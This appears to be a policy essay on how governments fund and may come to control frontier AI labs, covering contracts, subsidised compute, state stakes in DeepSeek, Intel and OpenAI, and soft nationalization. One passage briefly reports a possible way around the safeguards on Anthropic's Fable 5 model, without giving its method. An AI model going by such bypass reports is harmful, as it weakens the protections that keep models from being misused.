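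Anthropic's experience in 2026 partly tests how much losing government business matters to a lab. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that the government designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws, one covering defence supply chains and the other covering information technology across the government. Denford and colleagues explain that this effectively ended Anthropic's federal work well beyond the Pentagon. A federal judge overturned the designation in August. Anthropic's valuation still rose from $380 billion in February to $965 billion in September. Investors evidently did not think that losing government business would destroy the company, though some may have expected it to win in court.

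The government also found Anthropic hard to replace. After the ban, US Central Command reportedly used Claude to identify targets in Iran, and the National Security Agency was reportedly using the company's Mythos model. A lab with a weaker product and fewer private customers would have less protection. Mistral had just over 125 customers in September 2026, so losing one ministry could hurt it, especially if other French public bodies left too.

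### Do government contracts make firms grow?

Research on other industries suggests that government contracts can help a company grow. In *Procuring Firm Growth* (2015), the economists Claudio Ferraz, Frederico Finan and Dimitri Szerman studied Brazilian companies that bid for federal contracts. Winning at least one contract in a quarter raised a company's growth that quarter by 2.2 percentage points. The effect lasted well beyond the contracts, partly because the winners went on to win more public auctions and enter new markets.

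The Chinese facial recognition study supports the same conclusion. Even firms whose police contracts came with little data later released more commercial software, although some of that growth might have happened anyway.

The type of contract seems to matter. *Opening up Military Innovation* (Sabrina Howell, Jason Rathje, John Van Reenen and Jun Wong, 2021) compared two kinds of US Air Force research award for small companies. Conventional awards asked for a particular technology, while open awards let companies propose anything the Air Force might find useful. The paper compared applicants that scored just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it, since the two groups should otherwise be similar. Winning an open award led to more venture capital, more patents and more defence contracts outside the research programme. Conventional awards had none of these effects, but they made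 a company more likely to win further awards from the same programme.

Most of these companies were tiny compared with a frontier developer. A first contract can show investors that a small company's product works, but OpenAI had raised $40 billion a few months before its defence award. The findings are probably more relevant to new labs, and perhaps to Mistral in its early years.

### Guaranteed demand and weak products

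The Air Force result supports a common objection to using contracts as industrial policy, which is that a lab with a guaranteed government customer has less reason to improve a mediocre model. The lab may also put more effort into pleasing officials than into winning other customers. If the model stays mediocre, public employees have to work with a worse tool. The risk is greatest when officials choose a supplier for its nationality, because the supplier then does not have to compete with better foreign models.

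Mistral does not fit this pattern well so far. Its chief financial officer says it is growing particularly fast in Asia and North America, where customers have little reason to support a French champion. Some may be paying for independence from the big American labs, though, rather than for a better model.

A government can reduce the problem by buying from several suppliers and keeping them in competition. The Pentagon did this in 2025 when it gave four labs the same contract ceiling, committed little money to each at the start and had them compete for individual orders, as Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025) explains. If a lab's model fell behind, the Pentagon could give the next order to another lab without cancelling a contract. Having several suppliers also protects the buyer. When the Pentagon announced its classified-network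 agreements, its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner".

Competition works less well once staff have built their routines around one product or when only a few suppliers have the necessary accreditation. Several of the eight companies approved for classified networks mainly provide chips or cloud computing, so the government has fewer than eight suppliers of frontier models to choose from.

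Splitting the orders also makes the government a weaker anchor customer. In the earlier example, a lab needed to recover $60 million, and a commitment of $90 million made the investment worthwhile. If the ministry divided the $90 million equally among three labs, each would get $30 million and none would build the secure version. The ministry could hold a competition and give the winner the whole contract for a limited time, but it would have to be willing to choose a different lab, possibly a foreign one, when the contract ended.

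## State money, computing power and shares

Besides paying a lab for things it wants to use, a government can support the lab directly by giving or lending it money, guaranteeing its debts, supplying compute or buying its shares. A state can own shares without having any say in the company, and a grant can come with strict conditions, even though shares are the more obvious way to gain control.

| Form of support | Cost to the state | What the lab gains | Rights that usually come with it |
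| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | The full amount, whatever happens | Money it need not repay | Spending rules and audits, sometimes repayment if the lab misses its targets |
| Loan | Losses if the lab defaults, plus any discount on the interest | Money now, often below the market rate | Regular accounts, limits on other borrowing, a claim on assets after a default |
| Loan guarantee | Nothing at first, but the unpaid debt if the lab defaults | Cheaper loans from private banks | Similar to a loan, often with a fee |
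| Subsidised compute | The chips and electricity, or the discount on renting them | Training time it might not be able to buy | Time limits and rules on use, sometimes a duty to publish the model |
| Share purchase | The price of the shares, which may fall to nothing or multiply | Money with no repayment date | A claim on profits, plus any votes, board seats or vetoes in the agreement |

Suppose a lab needs £100 million for a year and has a one in five chance of failing and repaying nothing. A grant costs the state £100 million. A loan at 5 per cent interest brings back £105 million in four cases out of five, or £84 million on average, so its expected cost is £16 million. A private lender would have to charge 25 per cent to break even, so the state loan saves a surviving lab £20 million in interest. If the state guarantees a bank loan at 5 per cent, its expected cost rises to £21 million,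 less any fee it charges, because the bank keeps the interest. A state that buys a tenth of the lab for £100 million loses that money if the lab fails, but its shares are worth £300 million if the lab triples in value.

Unlike money, compute can't be spent on anything else, and the supplier can stop providing it. It can also be worth more than its price when chips are scarce. 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*, reports that the price in China of a server with eight of Nvidia's B300 chips rose in four months from about 15 million yuan to 19 million, more than five times the price in most countries.

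### What a shareholder can stop

An ordinary share gives its holder a claim on the company's profits and value (economic rights) and a say in its decisions (voting rights). A company can separate the two by issuing shares without votes or by putting investors into a partnership that someone else runs.

An investor with only economic rights can't vote down a lab's decisions, but it can refuse to invest again. That may be a serious threat to a lab that needs to raise money every year.

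An investor's power to block a company's decisions depends on its share of the votes. A majority normally chooses the board. In Britain the most important decisions, such as changing a company's constitution, need 75 per cent of the votes cast, so a holder of just over 25 per cent can block them. The equivalent threshold in China is two-thirds, so blocking takes more than a third. A government with 5 per cent of the votes usually can't block anything on its own, but it may learn a good deal about the company. Chinese law, for example, lets even a small shareholder in a limited company ask to inspect the accounts.

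A golden share gives a government a veto over named decisions, however small the share is. The US government got one in June 2025, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel. U.S. Steel now needs the president's consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, transfer production or jobs abroad, or close certain plants before agreed dates. The share carries no claim on profits. According to The Wall Street Journal, the administration used its position that September to stop the company from ending production at a plant in Illinois.

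In China, small state holdings often come with a board seat. In 2021 a state-backed company bought 1 per cent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. The other two can outvote the state's appointee, but the appointee hears about the company's plans in advance.

A golden share in a lab could carry narrow or broad powers. If Britain had held a veto over the sale of DeepMind, ministers could have blocked Google's purchase in 2014 without gaining any say over research. The founders' shares would have been worth less, though, because the company couldn't have been sold freely. A veto over model releases or foreign customers would reduce the lab's autonomy much more.

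European law limits France's power to block a sale of Mistral. In 2003 the European Court of Justice ruled against Britain's golden share in the airport operator BAA because it restricted the free movement of capital. A year earlier the court had accepted Belgium's golden shares in two energy companies because they protected energy supplies and let the government object only on narrow grounds. A French veto over the sale of Mistral would probably need a similarly specific security reason.

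### DeepSeek's first funding round

In May 2026 the Chinese state seemed likely to take a leading role in DeepSeek's first sale of shares to outsiders. According to Lazarus, the lead investor would be the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, which finances the country's chipmakers.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was the largest investor in the company's funding round that closed in June, contributing about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The internet company Tencent was expected to put in about 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL about 5 billion, according to Dina (2026) in *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure*.

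The state's money came from a separate body, the national AI fund, which invested about 1 billion yuan. That was only 2 per cent of the round, far too little to lead it. The May reports described a deal that was still under negotiation, but they may have been partly right about the source of the money, because when China set up the AI fund in January 2025, company records listed the third phase of the Big Fund as the source of nearly all its capital.

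The AI fund got better terms than any other outside investor. It bought its shares directly from the company and kept its votes. According to 智东西, every other outside investor had to put its money into a vehicle controlled by Liang, give up its votes and promise to hold its stake for five years unless DeepSeek went public sooner. The vehicle is a limited partnership, in which a general partner makes the decisions and the limited partners supply money. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, reports that Liang owns 99 per cent of the general partner.

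*DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (敖, 2026) reports that the AI fund holds 0.28 per cent of DeepSeek, according to the company registry. AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026) describes a stock-exchange filing by a luggage maker that had invested in DeepSeek through another fund. That other fund paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265 per cent of the lab, which values it at about 351 billion yuan (67 billion Singapore dollars). At that price, the AI fund's investment of just under 1 billion yuan would buy about 0.28 per cent, which matches the registry.

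The registry showed the investors' partnership holding 8.52 per cent, worth about 30 billion yuan at the same price. With Liang's 20 billion and the AI fund's 1 billion, the total is about 51 billion, which matches the figure in the Chinese press. The whole round was therefore worth about 15 per cent of DeepSeek, so the AI fund's 2 per cent of the money bought only 0.3 per cent of the company. AsiaOne cautions that the filing doesn't specify whether the shares were new or carried special rights, so the valuation is an estimate.

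### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. It doubled its target partway through because chips were getting more expensive and it wanted a cash reserve in case investors lost enthusiasm for AI. By the end of October it had raised 105.5 billion yuan ($15.8 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) puts the company's value after the round at about 615.5 billion yuan.

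State investors supplied 27 per cent of this round, or about 28.5 billion yuan. At the higher price, that would buy 1,500 B300 servers, or 12,000 chips. The investors included the telecoms operators China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the brokers CICC and CITIC Securities, each of which put in between 2 and 8 billion yuan. The AI fund invested another 1 billion.

State investors' stake from both rounds is now just under 5 per cent of the company, but almost none of it carries votes. The October investors went into a second partnership with the same general partner. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (2026), Liang still owns about 67 per cent of DeepSeek himself. The second partnership owns another 17 per cent, and Liang controls its votes, so he has well over four-fifths of the total.

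The AI fund probably invested directly again. DeepSeek's registered capital grew by slightly more than the new partnership's holding. The difference is about 0.16 per cent of the company, which is what 1 billion yuan would have bought. If the fund did buy that stake, it now has about 0.4 per cent of the votes. It can then obtain information and attend shareholders' meetings, but it cannot block a decision unless a private agreement allows it to.

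Some of these investors may also have had ordinary business reasons to invest. China Mobile sells cloud services that run AI models, and 郭 reports that DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing in Shanghai. Treating every state-owned company as an arm of the government probably overstates how closely officials directed the round.

The growing role of state money may matter more in later funding rounds, because a lab with fewer private investors to choose from will find it harder to turn down conditions from the state. Lazarus cites data from the research firm PitchBook showing that government-linked investors took part in fewer than ten Chinese AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025. In April 2026, China's main economic planning agency told three other AI companies, Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance, not to accept American capital without its approval.

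### The terms for Intel and Sarvam AI

The best-documented recent American example is the chipmaker Intel. In August 2025 the US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 9.9 per cent of the company, at $20.47 a share when the market price was nearly $25. It funded the purchase with money Congress had already set aside for grants to Intel, mostly under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law to support American chipmaking. Sebastian Mallaby noted in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* (2026) that the stake had made the government Intel's largest shareholder and was worth tens of billions of dollars by July 2026.

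Under the terms that Intel announced, the government has no board seat and no special right to information. It agreed to vote its shares as the board recommends, with limited exceptions. It also got a warrant, which gives it the right to buy another 5 per cent of Intel at $20 a share. The government can use the warrant only if Intel stops owning at least 51 per cent of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. This discourages Intel from selling control of that business, because a sale would let the government dilute the other shareholders.

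Intel warned investors that having the state as a shareholder could harm its business abroad, where it earned 76 per cent of its revenue. A frontier AI developer with many foreign customers would have the same concern.

India first supported Sarvam AI, a lab in Bengaluru, with computing power. In April 2025 the government chose it to build an Indian language model and gave it use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, or about 18 million chip-hours. Indian press reports put the subsidy at about 990 million rupees, or roughly 55 rupees per chip-hour. Such an allocation gives the state no shareholder votes, but a lab that wants to keep training on the same scale needs either another allocation or the money to rent the chips.

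The small government stake in Sarvam that Kalash described would be a further step. India doesn't appear to have published terms for the stake, so it isn't clear whether the shares would come with voting rights or a board seat.

### The proposed stake in OpenAI

On 5 June 2026 President Trump told reporters that the government might take stakes in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont, had also argued for partial public ownership a few days earlier. A day after Trump's remarks, Chen (2026) wrote in *The Trump administration is reportedly in talks about taking a stake* that the administration was discussing a possible deal with OpenAI but had not settled the details.

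The Financial Times reported a more specific proposal on 2 July, which Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) summarised. OpenAI and other leading American labs would each put 5 per cent of their shares into a government fund. NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026) says the model was the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued that the public would then share directly in the gains from AI. OpenAI had called for a "public wealth fund" in April.

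OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March, so a 5 per cent stake would be worth $42.6 billion. That is about $125 per American, in shares of a company that loses money. Contributions from other labs would increase the total, but in July it was unclear whether Anthropic or any other competitor supported the idea. A deal of this size would probably need an act of Congress.

The state usually pays for shares, but under this proposal it would get them for free. In the podcast, Mallaby suggested that OpenAI might want Trump's goodwill or government contracts. His co-host Rebecca Patterson pointed out that OpenAI, unlike Intel, had plenty of access to capital, though Mallaby was less sure of its finances. It is also hard to judge how voluntary the offer was, because the White House had recently asked OpenAI to limit the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of government-approved partners.

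| Company | What the state provides | State's share of the company | State's votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek, both rounds | About 29.5 billion yuan | Just under 5% | Probably about 0.4% |
| Intel | $8.9 billion, from money set aside for grants | 9.9% at purchase | 9.9%, normally cast as the board recommends |
| Sarvam AI | Subsidised compute | A small stake, reported as possible | No published terms |
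| OpenAI, as proposed | No cash | 5% | No published terms |

A 5 per cent holding in OpenAI would give the government little power through shareholder votes alone. If every leading lab contributed the same share, the arrangement wouldn't favour one lab over another either. It might affect regulation more, because the government would own part of the companies it regulates, and a strict safety rule could reduce the value of a fund that pays dividends to voters.

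By early December 2026 nobody had announced an agreement, and there had been little public news of the talks since July.

### Does state money help companies?

There is fairly encouraging evidence that research grants help small companies. Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) used the same method as the Air Force study to examine American companies that applied for grants from the Department of Energy. A first grant of $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10 to 19 per cent, and led to more patents and revenue. Second grants of about $1 million had little effect. The first grants seem to have helped because companies used them to build prototypes and find out whether their technology worked.

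Evidence on state venture capital, where a public fund buys shares in young companies, is more mixed. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (Brander, Du and Hellmann, 2015) compared companies in many countries by who had invested in them. Companies with both government and private investors raised more money than those with only private investors, and much more than those with only government investors. They were also more likely to go public or be sold. This may partly reflect which companies the public funds chose, since a fund can easily join a deal that private investors already like.

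Public money can also drive out private money. Douglas Cumming and Jeffrey MacIntosh (2006), in *Crowding Out Private Equity*, studied Canadian venture funds whose investors got generous tax breaks. These funds could outbid unsubsidised competitors for shares. Cumming and MacIntosh concluded that the subsidised funds displaced so much private investment that the total supply of venture capital probably fell.

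In an experiment in China, Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu (2024), in *Investing with the Government*, asked managers of private investment funds to rate profiles of possible investors. The economists varied the profiles at random and used the ratings to suggest real partners, which gave the managers a reason to answer honestly. On average, the managers preferred investors without government ties, and this preference was strongest among the best-performing funds. Further questions suggested that fear of political interference was the main reason.

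These managers ran funds, not labs, but their answers suggest that the companies with the most alternatives will be the least willing to take state money. DeepSeek partly fits this pattern. It accepted a lot of state money in October but granted voting rights for almost none of it, which a weaker company might not have managed.

These findings, like the Air Force results, come from companies much smaller than a frontier developer. For a lab that can raise billions privately, state money may only replace other investors' money. It is more likely to make a difference to a new lab, or to one in a country with few large private investors.

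### The soft budget constraint

The main economic objection to funding a national champion is that the firm may stop worrying about losses. The Hungarian economist János Kornai used the term "soft budget constraint" to describe state-owned firms in socialist economies, whose managers expected the government to cover their losses. Private firms that expect a rescue can have a soft budget constraint too.

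Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that even a rational funder can create this problem. A project that costs C in total and will be worth V when finished is worth starting only if V > C. Once the funder has spent S, that money is gone whether or not the project continues, so the project is worth finishing whenever V > C − S.

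Suppose a state-funded lab is building a model that will cost £1.5 billion and be worth £700 million. The project should never be started. But if the state discovers the problem after spending £1 billion, it does better to finish than to stop, because another £500 million will produce a model worth £700 million. A lab that expects the state to keep paying has less reason to avoid bad projects.

Defenders of state funding reply that the state can pay in stages. If it funds a £1.5 billion project £100 million at a time and learns after two payments that the result will be worth only £700 million, it will stop, because finishing would cost another £1.3 billion. But it has to discover the problem before it has spent £800 million, because from then on finishing would cost no more than the result is worth. That may be difficult in AI, where a lab often can't tell how good a model will be until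 late in training, and officials know less than the lab does.

National champions make the problem worse because a government may value having a domestic lab for its own sake. If ministers think keeping the lab open is worth an extra £700 million for national security, the finished project is worth £1.4 billion to them, and they will keep paying even after the second stage. Supporting two labs would help because the country would still have one if the other failed.

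Matched funding is another answer. The state invests only if private investors also risk their own money. Israel's Yozma programme of 1993 put $80 million into ten new venture funds this way. The government provided about 40 per cent of each fund's money, and the private partners could buy out its share within five years at a preset price, which most did. The buyout option let successful investors keep more of the profit and gave the state a planned exit. Matching works poorly, though, if private investors expect a government rescue, because their willingness to invest then partly reflects confidence in the government.

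DeepSeek seems to have a fairly hard budget constraint so far. State investors supplied about 19 per cent of the money in its two rounds, and Liang has a large part of his own fortune at risk. Intel's share deal, by contrast, loosened its budget constraint. Intel was due to receive its CHIPS Act grants as it met construction milestones, but the deal removed those milestones and paid $5.7 billion sooner. Taxpayers gained a claim on Intel's profits but gave up the right to withhold money if the company fell behind.

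## How dependence on a sponsor becomes control

A sponsor that has to renew its support every year or two keeps the power to withhold money that Washington gave up at Intel. The argument that this power can grow into control over a lab has four premises:

1. The lab comes to need something that the state supplies.
2. The lab cannot replace it quickly.
3. The state can credibly threaten to withdraw it.
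4. The state wants decisions that the lab would not otherwise make.

If all four are true, the lab has a reason to change its research, staff, customers or ownership to keep its sponsor happy, even if no official orders it to.

### How a lab comes to need its sponsor

The sociologist Richard Emerson argued in 1962 that power belongs to a relationship, not to a person. In his account, A depends on B more when A badly wants something that B controls, and less when A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*, a set of university lecture notes, writes this as:

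P_BA = D_AB

B's advantage over A is then D_AB − D_BA. The subtraction matters because a lab and a ministry may depend on each other.

*The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied Emerson's idea to companies and public bodies, an approach that became known as resource dependence theory. It argued that an organisation depends on a supplier to the extent that the resource is important, the supplier is free to decide who gets it, and alternatives are scarce. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Nienhüser, 2008) points out that a resource can be a tiny part of an organisation's costs and still be critical if the organisation could not function without it. An export licence, for example, costs a lab almost nothing, but a lab with mostly foreign customers might not survive without one.

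Two studies in the book tested whether companies that depend on a government do more of what it wants. In Israel, managers whose firms sold more to the government said they would give up more profit to invest in an area the government wanted to develop. In the United States, defence contractors that depended more on government business replied more positively to women who asked about jobs, at a time when the law required contractors to recruit more women.

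Both results are correlations, and companies that already shared the government's aims may have won more of its business. The Israeli managers also said only what they would do, not what they had done. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, criticise the book's other evidence, on mergers and shared directors, because it compares whole industries and may not hold for individual firms. The two studies of government customers are more relevant to AI labs, but they concern fairly small concessions, and neither tested whether a company would change its main product to please the state.

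Private suppliers sell most of what the state can offer an AI lab, which is the best argument that labs don't need the state. The largest American labs can raise money from investors and rent chips from cloud companies. But only a government can grant an export licence, a building permit or approval to handle secret data. Private suppliers may also work closely with the state. According to The Cairo Review, public reporting suggests that Amazon's cloud division told US officials about a possible way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 model before the government restricted access to it. A lab that rents chips from a company with such ties is less independent of Washington than it appears from its contracts.

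A lab might also look for support in another country, as foreign oil companies did when Canada introduced its National Energy Program. They moved their rigs out of the country, cancelled investments and got the US government to take their side, and they defeated the programme, according to research cited in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004).

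A national champion would find it harder to do the same. A lab can copy a model to a foreign data centre fairly quickly, but moving its staff and replacing its power supply would take much longer. Its own government can also block alternatives, as Beijing did when it told three Chinese AI companies not to take American capital without approval. A champion that leaves probably loses the support it was trying to protect, unless another government offers something similar.

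### Can the state credibly withdraw its support?

In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), the economist Raymond Vernon explained why a company's bargaining position can get worse after it invests. A mining company choosing between countries can demand low taxes and other favourable terms. Once it has dug the mine, it cannot move it, and the government may have learned enough to manage without the company. The government can then raise taxes or even seize the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain. *The realist adjusts the sails* (Eden, 2000) recounts that he later summed up the government's attitude as "What have you done for me lately?"

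Vernon's theory was about foreign companies, but Eden sees signs in Vernon's last book that governments in rich countries were starting to make similar demands of their own multinationals. A sponsored lab could face the same problem. It can negotiate before it accepts a subsidy to build a data centre, but it has much less to bargain with once it has built one that needs subsidised electricity to break even.

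The main objection is that a government can keep digging copper from the same mine, but it wants a lab's next model as well as its current one. Eden and colleagues cite a study by Stephen Kobrin that found that manufacturers' bargains with governments generally did not get worse for the manufacturers over time, particularly in high technology. A company that keeps bringing new products gives the government a reason to treat it well.

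This objection is stronger for frontier AI than for most industries. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard draws on several years of technical work at a frontier lab to argue that a model loses its lead within about three months. A government that seized a model would soon need a new one, and the researchers needed to build it could resign or stop working late. In jhallard's hypothetical scenario, officials force a lab to remove a model's refusals. Senior staff leave, investors lose confidence, and the government ends up controlling a lab that has fallen behind. The Cairo Review describes a similar risk in China, where a nationalised lab could lose its best researchers and fall behind despite privileged access to state compute.

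A scenario can show how coercion might backfire but not how often it would. The state's need for a lab also gives the lab less protection if a rival's model is nearly as good. And officials can apply pressure without withdrawing all support. A ministry that would never shut down its only domestic lab could still cut the lab's compute allocation by a tenth or delay a permit for three months. Such threats are more credible because carrying them out would harm the state less.

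The researchers' bargaining power may not last either. jhallard compares a lab that relies on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee largely automated research. Governments have long experience pressuring executives, so the automated lab would be easier to control. AI already does a growing share of the research at leading labs, though it is unclear how soon the labs could manage without their best people.

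Law and politics limit the state as well. Jaquette gives the example of an electricity company, which supplies something every organisation needs but cannot simply refuse to sell it. A government with a binding five-year contract is in a similar position until the contract ends. Courts can also overturn government decisions, as a federal judge did in August with the supply chain risk designation against Anthropic.

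Legal protection is weakest for support that a champion gets and its rivals do not. A lab rarely has a legal right to another grant or another six months of chips, and officials can decline to renew either without alleging any wrongdoing. Political allies may protect a lab better than the law does. Chile nationalised its copper mines in 1971. According to a study by Theodore Moran that Eden and colleagues describe, Kennecott, which had built alliances at home and abroad, got nearly full compensation for its investments, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing.

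### Why the state wants different decisions

A sponsor has reason to use its influence over a lab only when their aims differ. Eden and colleagues criticise older theories for assuming that companies and governments always have conflicting aims. Both may want a successful domestic lab, but ministers also want jobs in particular places, support from particular groups and military uses that a lab may dislike.

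Shleifer and Vishny, in *Politicians and Firms* (1994), modelled how a politician can get such things from a company. The politician wants it to employ L more workers than it needs, because the jobs win votes, and can pay for them with a subsidy T from the treasury. If neither side pays bribes, which the full model allows, the two sides' gains are:

U_p = B(L) − C(T)

U_m = απ + T − wL

U_p is the politician's gain and U_m is the manager's. B(L) is the political benefit of L extra jobs, and C(T) is the political cost of a subsidy T. C(T) is usually less than T because taxpayers provide the money. π is the company's profit before the extra hiring, α is the share of its cash flow that belongs to managers and private shareholders, and w is the wage. The extra jobs can stand for any decision the company would not otherwise make.

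Suppose a lab is fully private (α = 1) and makes £50 million a year. A minister wants it to hire staff it doesn't need in a marginal constituency, at a cost of £20 million a year. The jobs are worth £30 million to the minister, and a £25 million subsidy has a political cost to the minister of £10 million. If the lab controls its own hiring, it can hire the staff in return for the subsidy and end up with 50 + 25 − 20 = £55 million. The minister gains 30 − 10 = £20 million. Both are better off, and taxpayers pay £25 million for jobs that produce nothing.

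The result changes if the minister controls the lab's hiring, for instance by making it a condition of a permit. The minister can then demand up to £50 million of unneeded hiring without offering a subsidy, because the lab's owners pay for it. Shleifer and Vishny conclude that a private company under tight political control can end up more overstaffed than a state-owned one. Private ownership therefore gives a lab little protection unless the lab also controls its own decisions.

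In the model, a company that controls its own decisions can always reject a subsidy and be no worse off. A lab that has relied on a subsidy for several years may no longer be able to give it up without a loss. Suppose the lab in the example has ordered chips it can't afford without the £25 million, so it would make £55 million with the subsidy but only £30 million if it lost it. The lab would then accept further demands costing it almost £25 million to keep the subsidy. That could leave it with little more than £30 million, when it would have made £50 million if it had never accepted the subsidy.

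Voters' dislike of subsidies for profitable companies can limit deals that exchange government money for political favours. When Shleifer and Vishny added this limit to their model, profitable companies cut unneeded workers after privatisation, while unprofitable ones kept trading political favours for money. OpenAI still loses money, as new labs usually do, so this limit may not protect labs much for now.

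### When a lab gives way

A simple rule brings these considerations together. A lab complies with a demand when:

cost of complying < probability of punishment × loss if punished

The table applies the rule to three invented labs. The government asks each to drop a foreign customer, which would cost the lab £50 million, and each estimates a 30 per cent chance of punishment if it refuses.

| | No sponsorship | Light sponsorship | Heavy sponsorship |
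| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss from powers the state has over any lab | £100 million | £100 million | £100 million |
| Loss from withdrawal of support | £0 | £20 million | £300 million |
| Total possible loss | £100 million | £120 million | £400 million |
| Expected loss from refusing | £30 million | £36 million | £120 million |
| Decision | Refuses | Refuses | Complies |

States can also coerce labs they never sponsored, for instance through export law, which is the strongest objection to the dependence argument. In the table, even the unsponsored lab expects to lose £30 million by refusing, so it would comply with a demand that cost it only £20 million.

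The cost of sponsorship is therefore only the exposure it adds. Light sponsorship adds £6 million to the expected loss and heavy sponsorship adds £90 million. Heavy sponsorship changes the outcome only for demands that cost between £30 million and £120 million, because all three labs would accept a cheaper demand and refuse a more expensive one.

The state may also be more likely to withdraw support than to use its general powers, because a lab can challenge an export restriction in court but usually can't challenge a decision not to renew a grant. If the state has a 40 per cent chance of withdrawing support and a 10 per cent chance of using its general powers, the expected loss is £10 million for the unsponsored lab, £18 million for the lightly sponsored one and £130 million for the heavily sponsored one.

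However, a government may hesitate to damage a lab it has paid for. If this hesitation cuts the probability of punishment to 10 per cent, the heavily sponsored lab's expected loss is only £40 million, and it refuses to drop the customer.

Nienhüser explains that a company which complies encourages further demands, because others take its compliance as a sign that pressure works. If the heavily sponsored lab expects to face another £80 million of demands after it drops the customer, complying would cost it £130 million in total. It expects to lose £120 million by refusing, so it does better to refuse at the start.

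Real labs can only guess at these numbers, and a lab that fears closure may give way at a much lower probability than the rule implies. A lab may also drop a project before officials ask it to, because it expects them to object. Outsiders would then see no threat or refusal, so a count of public disputes probably understates a sponsor's influence.

### Soft nationalization

In 2024 the AI governance researchers Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke wrote that they expected a "soft nationalization" of American frontier labs. They argued that as security worries grew, officials would use one policy tool after another and turn to full ownership only as a last resort.

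Cheng and Katzke were responding to predictions of a new Manhattan Project, in which the government would bring all frontier research into a single programme. They thought this unlikely for legal and practical reasons. Some labs belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion, which have built their long-term plans around AI. A takeover could also slow research, and the government could probably meet its security needs with less drastic measures.

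They listed thirteen sets of policy levers in four groups, each ranging from mild to severe. The table gives an example from each end and compares them with what had happened in the United States by early December 2026.

| Group | Mild lever | Severe lever | Events since the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Management and governance | Monitoring and inspections | Government approval or choice of executives | A voluntary scheme for early government access to new models |
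| Operations | Reports on large training runs | A government agency as the only distributor of advanced AI | A licence requirement for foreign users of two Anthropic models, lifted for Fable within three weeks |
| Security | Security clearances for key researchers | Government employment of researchers, in the extreme case by conscription | The same licence requirement briefly covered Anthropic's own foreign staff |
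| Finance | A minority stake | Purchase of the whole company | A stake in Intel, and talks about 5 per cent of OpenAI |

The forecast has been fairly accurate so far. The government has become more involved in all four areas without nationalising a frontier lab. Events have also moved faster than in Cheng and Katzke's illustrative scenarios. In the mildest, set in 2027, the government limits where leading researchers can work and travel, and posts officials inside the labs. By June 2026, Washington had already restricted who could use a lab's best models.

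Officials have not chosen combinations of levers to suit the circumstances as methodically as Cheng and Katzke expected. According to The Cairo Review, intelligence agencies, White House officials, labs and cloud companies seem to have improvised the decision on Fable 5. Government control has also loosened at times. Washington soon lifted the restriction on Fable, and President Trump's June executive order on frontier models rejected compulsory approval before release.

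The forecast was also easy to fulfil because the list of levers is broad and includes ordinary contracts and incident reports, which governments use in many industries. When a reader objected that some of these levers were too weak to count as soft nationalization, Cheng and Katzke agreed. A stricter test is whether the state has overridden a particular lab's decision. The licence requirement passes that test, but voluntary access to new models does not, unless refusing has become risky. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives believe the government now expects early access.

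The Cairo Review expects American control to grow in stages. The government would first want to know what labs are building, then set conditions on training and release, and then bring selected models into its secret work. It would consider a formal takeover only if these measures failed or a crisis occurred. Otherwise, labs would remain private but operate like defence contractors.

The government can use many of these levers against a lab it has never sponsored, so they are mostly a risk that every lab faces. Coercion can also lead to sponsorship. In jhallard's scenario, government pressure scares off the lab's investors and leaves it unable to pay for the chips it has ordered. The government then guarantees the lab's debts to prevent wider economic damage and demands board seats in return.

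### When a champion captures its sponsor

The state can become dependent too. A champion captures its sponsor when officials start to make decisions for the company's benefit instead of the public's. In one explanation, which Shleifer and Vishny attribute to Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, a well-meaning politician knows too little about a project to supervise it, so managers can win over the officials in charge. Shleifer and Vishny doubt that this explains failing coal mines, whose losses everyone can see, but find it plausible for research and development. The theory probably fits a frontier lab well, because officials often have to ask the lab itself how capable and dangerous its next model will be.

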